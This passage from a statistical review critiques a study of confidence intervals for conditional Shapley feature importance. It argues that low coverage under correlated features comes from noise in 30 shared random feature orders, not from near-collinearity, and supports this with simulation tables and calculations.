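A moment of order above 2 therefore exists only if the correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value. The limit is tighter with more features. If ten features all have the same positive correlation $\rho$ with one another, splitting them into two groups of five gives group totals with correlation $5\rho/(1+4\rho)$, which is below 0.5 only when $\rho < 1/6$. These conditions are sufficient for the theorem, so the intervals may still be valid when the conditions are violated, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

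The mean absolute SHAP value is the more popular summary, but it is harder to put a confidence interval around because $|\phi|$ has a corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$ and let $\beta$ grow with the sample size. A larger $\beta$ reduces the bias from smoothing but makes the curve bend more sharply at zero, which magnifies the effect of errors in $\hat\phi$. If the density of $|\phi|$ is bounded near zero, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$, and the error in the estimated attributions must then shrink faster than about $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$.

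When a feature has no importance, the leading random term in the estimate vanishes, so the Gaussian approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum value for the estimated variance, which keeps the confidence interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

### Assumptions for the conditional version

Gnasso takes the model $f$ as given, so only the conditional expectations $v(S)$ are unknown. This version needs no density ratio, but it assumes that the data density has a positive lower bound and that the conditional distributions can be learned at a rate faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For cases where the model of dependence is wrong, Gnasso also assumes that the value function is Lipschitz in total variation, meaning that if two conditional distributions are a total variation distance $t$ apart, their values of $v(S)$ differ by at most $L_v t$.

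The last assumption holds for any bounded model. If predictions never exceed $B$ in absolute value, the inequality used in Lemma 2 gives $L_v = 2B$. The first assumption is more restrictive, because a Gaussian density falls towards zero in every direction. The theory therefore doesn't cover Gnasso's own simulations, although their results for independent features suggest that this matters little in practice.

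The rate of $n^{-1/4}$ is enough because the estimation error again enters only as a square. Using an estimate $\hat v(S)$ in place of $v(S)$ raises the mean squared error by exactly $\mathbb E(\hat v(S) - v(S))^2$, which is the identity behind the $\text{MSE}_v$ score. Gnasso's proof, as written, bounds the bias by the first power of the error, which would not justify the result, but this identity repairs the proof.

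The estimator splits the data into three folds. For each fold, it fits a Gaussian copula to the other two and draws unobserved values from the fitted conditional distributions. It averages the change in squared error over 30 random feature orders, since using every order quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Squaring an average of a few draws would overstate the error, so the estimator uses two independent batches of draws to remove that bias.

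### Results on Gaussian features

Gnasso's first simulation has five independent standardized Gaussian features with true importances of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the values that the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ would give. With 500 records, coverage over 100 repetitions was between 0.91 and 0.96 for every feature, consistent with the intended 0.95.

Another test used $f = 2x_1 + x_3$ with a correlation of 0.8 between features 1 and 2. The conditional method correctly found feature 2 significant in all 60 repetitions (its true importance is 1.28). A marginal version of the same estimator, for which the true importance of feature 2 is 0, found it significant in 5 per cent of repetitions. However, the conditional intervals covered the true importances of features 1 and 2 only 77 and 70 per cent of the time.

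A third simulation reused the first model and varied the correlation between features 1 and 2. At $\rho = 0.9$, coverage fell to 0.73 for feature 1 and 0.68 for feature 2. Coverage stayed roughly correct for the independent features.

### The wrong copula

Intervals can also fail because the fitted model of dependence is wrong. Let $C^*$ be the true copula and $C^\dagger$ the closest copula in the family being fitted, as measured by KL divergence. For a model bounded by $B$, Gnasso uses Pinsker's inequality to show that fitting $C^\dagger$ changes any importance by at most

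$$4B\,(2B + L_v)\,\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(C^* \,\|\, C^\dagger)}.$$

The bound correctly goes to zero as the fit improves, but it is too loose to use as a margin of error. For a classifier, subtracting 1/2 from the predictions changes no importance and gives $B = 1/2$ and $L_v = 1$, so the bound is $4\sqrt{2D_{KL}}$. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so no importance can exceed 1/4, and the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 0.002. Treating two Gaussian features as independent when their correlation is 0.06 already produces a divergence of about 0.002.

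To test misspecification, Gnasso drew features 1 and 2 from a Clayton copula, under which low values occur together more often than high ones, and fitted a Gaussian copula. Coverage was 0.80 for feature 1 and 0.88 for feature 2, with average errors of −0.109 and +0.094. Gnasso attributes these results to the wrong copula, but the dependence was also strong, comparable by Kendall's rank correlation to a Gaussian pair with $\rho = 0.87$. Coverage was even lower at $\rho = 0.9$ with the right copula, so the test cannot separate the effect of a wrong copula from that of strong dependence.

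### Does near-collinearity explain the failure?

Gnasso attributes the low coverage at $\rho = 0.9$ to the failure of a regularity condition. As two features become nearly collinear, the conditional distributions become nearly degenerate, and the constant in the $n^{-1/4}$ condition becomes very large. Errors assumed to be negligible in the theory would then still matter at realistic sample sizes. Gnasso compares this to weak overlap in causal inference.

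The evidence comes from repeating the $\rho = 0.9$ simulation with more data. The table gives the results for feature 1, whose true importance is 4.585.

| Records | Average error | Spread of estimates | Reported standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.048 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | −0.038 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | +0.004 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The results do not support Gnasso's conclusion that the estimator is consistent because its bias vanishes. Consistency requires individual estimates to approach the true value, but their spread stays at 0.46. The evidence that the bias declines is also weak. Each average error comes from 50 repetitions and has a standard error of about 0.07, and all three are compatible with zero.

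A large constant also wouldn't explain why the ratio of the spread to the reported standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.1 as the sample grows. The correlation is 0.9 in every row, so the constant is the same throughout. The neglected errors should therefore shrink with larger samples, and the spread should approach the reported standard error.

The conditional distributions are also unlikely to be hard to learn here. With $m$ training records, the standard error of an estimated Gaussian correlation is about $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt m$, which falls as the correlation rises. When $n = 500$, there are 333 training records, and the standard error is 0.055 at $\rho = 0$ and 0.010 at $\rho = 0.9$. The resulting mean squared error in $v(\{2\})$ is about 0.0004, far too small to explain a spread of 0.51. The copula method must also estimate each feature's own distribution, but it does this one feature at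 a time, so correlation doesn't make it harder.

### Random feature orders as a rival explanation

The random choice of feature orders is a simpler possible explanation. The explanation that follows is an inference from Gnasso's published numbers and does not appear in the paper.

At $\rho = 0.9$, feature 1 explains $(2 + 0.9)^2 = 8.41$ units of variance if it comes before feature 2, but only $4(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.76$ if it comes after. Its true importance is the average, 4.585, because each feature comes first in half of all orders. In a sample of 30 orders, the share in which feature 1 comes first has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or about 9 percentage points.

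How much this matters depends on how the software uses the orders. If every record has its own 30 orders, the errors average out over hundreds of records. If all the records in a fold share the same 30 orders, they share the same error too, and only the averaging over three folds reduces it. The standard deviation from the choice of orders is then

$$(8.41 - 0.76) \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{30}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.40,$$

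however many records there are.

The variation between records can be calculated exactly for this model. Averaged over all orders, it gives standard errors of 0.290, 0.205 and 0.145 for the three sample sizes, which match the reported 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15. The reported standard errors seem to measure variation between records correctly but leave out another source of variation. Adding the variance from shared orders gives the following predictions.

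| Records | Spread: reported | Spread: predicted | Coverage: reported | Coverage: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The calculation has no fitted parameters. The alternatives fit much worse. The spread at 500 records would be about 0.29 with separate orders for each record, and 0.76 with one set of 30 orders for all three folds.

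The same calculation explains the pattern across correlations. The gap between a feature's contribution when it comes first and when it comes second is $4\rho + 5\rho^2$ for both features, so the orders add the same noise to both estimates. Feature 2 has the smaller standard error at low and moderate correlations, so its intervals should become unreliable at a lower correlation.

| $\rho$ | Feature 1: reported | Feature 1: predicted | Feature 2: reported | Feature 2: predicted |
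|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

With 60 repetitions, differences of about 0.05 could easily arise by chance. The fall to 0.78 at $\rho = 0.6$ is particularly hard to attribute to near-collinearity, since feature 1 explains only 36 per cent of the variance of feature 2 at that correlation.

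The match is poorer for the test with the unused feature, where shared orders would give coverage of 0.87 and 0.82 but Gnasso reports 0.77 and 0.70. Gaps that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty, so there may be a second cause.

Other work on Shapley importance treats the choice of orders or subsets as a separate source of error. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, use the result that an average over $m$ random orders has variance $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a feature's contribution across orders. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) computes its error bars for the random-order method from this variation. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) acknowledges that its error estimate depends heavily on which orders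 are sampled.

The closest precedent is Williamson and Feng's *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020). They use $n$ records and $m$ randomly chosen subsets to estimate how much each feature contributes to the best achievable prediction of an outcome. The variance of their estimate has one term for the records, which shrinks like $1/n$, and one for the subsets, which shrinks like $1/m$. Their theorem therefore requires $m$ to grow in proportion to $n$. Gnasso notes that the error from random orders becomes negligible if their number is at least comparable to $n$, but the simulations use 30 orders for up to 2,000 records.

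Gnasso varied the number of orders from 15 to 60 and found no material change in coverage. But those runs used independent features and an additive model, so each feature explains the same variance in every order, and the order noise is zero regardless of the number of orders. A check with exact conditional distributions also used independent features, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations either.

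### Settling the question and reporting importance

Gnasso's public code could show directly whether the records in a fold share their orders. Two changes to the $\rho = 0.9$ simulation would also help identify the cause of the low coverage. One is to use exact conditional distributions. If coverage stays low, estimation of those distributions is not the cause. The other is to raise the number of orders from 30 to 3,000. The orders are the cause if this reduces the spread at 2,000 records from 0.46 to about 0.15.

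With five features, there are only 32 subsets, so there is no need to sample orders. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque describe an exact method that uses every order when there are few features. When that takes too much computation, one can pair each random order with its reverse. Feature 1 then comes before feature 2 in exactly half of the orders, which would remove this source of noise in Gnasso's simulation and usually reduce it elsewhere.

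For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated features, or replacing the standard error with one from a bootstrap, which re-estimates the importance on resampled data. Grouping works under either explanation, because features 1 and 2 together explain 8.6 units of variance wherever the pair appears in the order. A bootstrap helps only if it draws new orders each time, because resampling records with the orders fixed would still miss the variation between orders. Gnasso's third suggestion, a more flexible model of the conditional distribution, would not reduce the noise from the orders.

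The question also affects Gnasso's results on real data. In the California housing data, total rooms, total bedrooms and number of households all rise with the size of a district, and the analysis again used 30 orders. All eight features were significant, with estimates at least 9.5 standard errors from zero, so most would probably remain significant if the standard errors were somewhat larger. The ranking of features with similar importance is less certain. Latitude has an estimated importance of 1.70 billion squared dollars and longitude 1.66 billion. The two are strongly correlated in California, where the coast runs from north-west to south-east, so a different draw of 30 orders could easily reverse their ranking.
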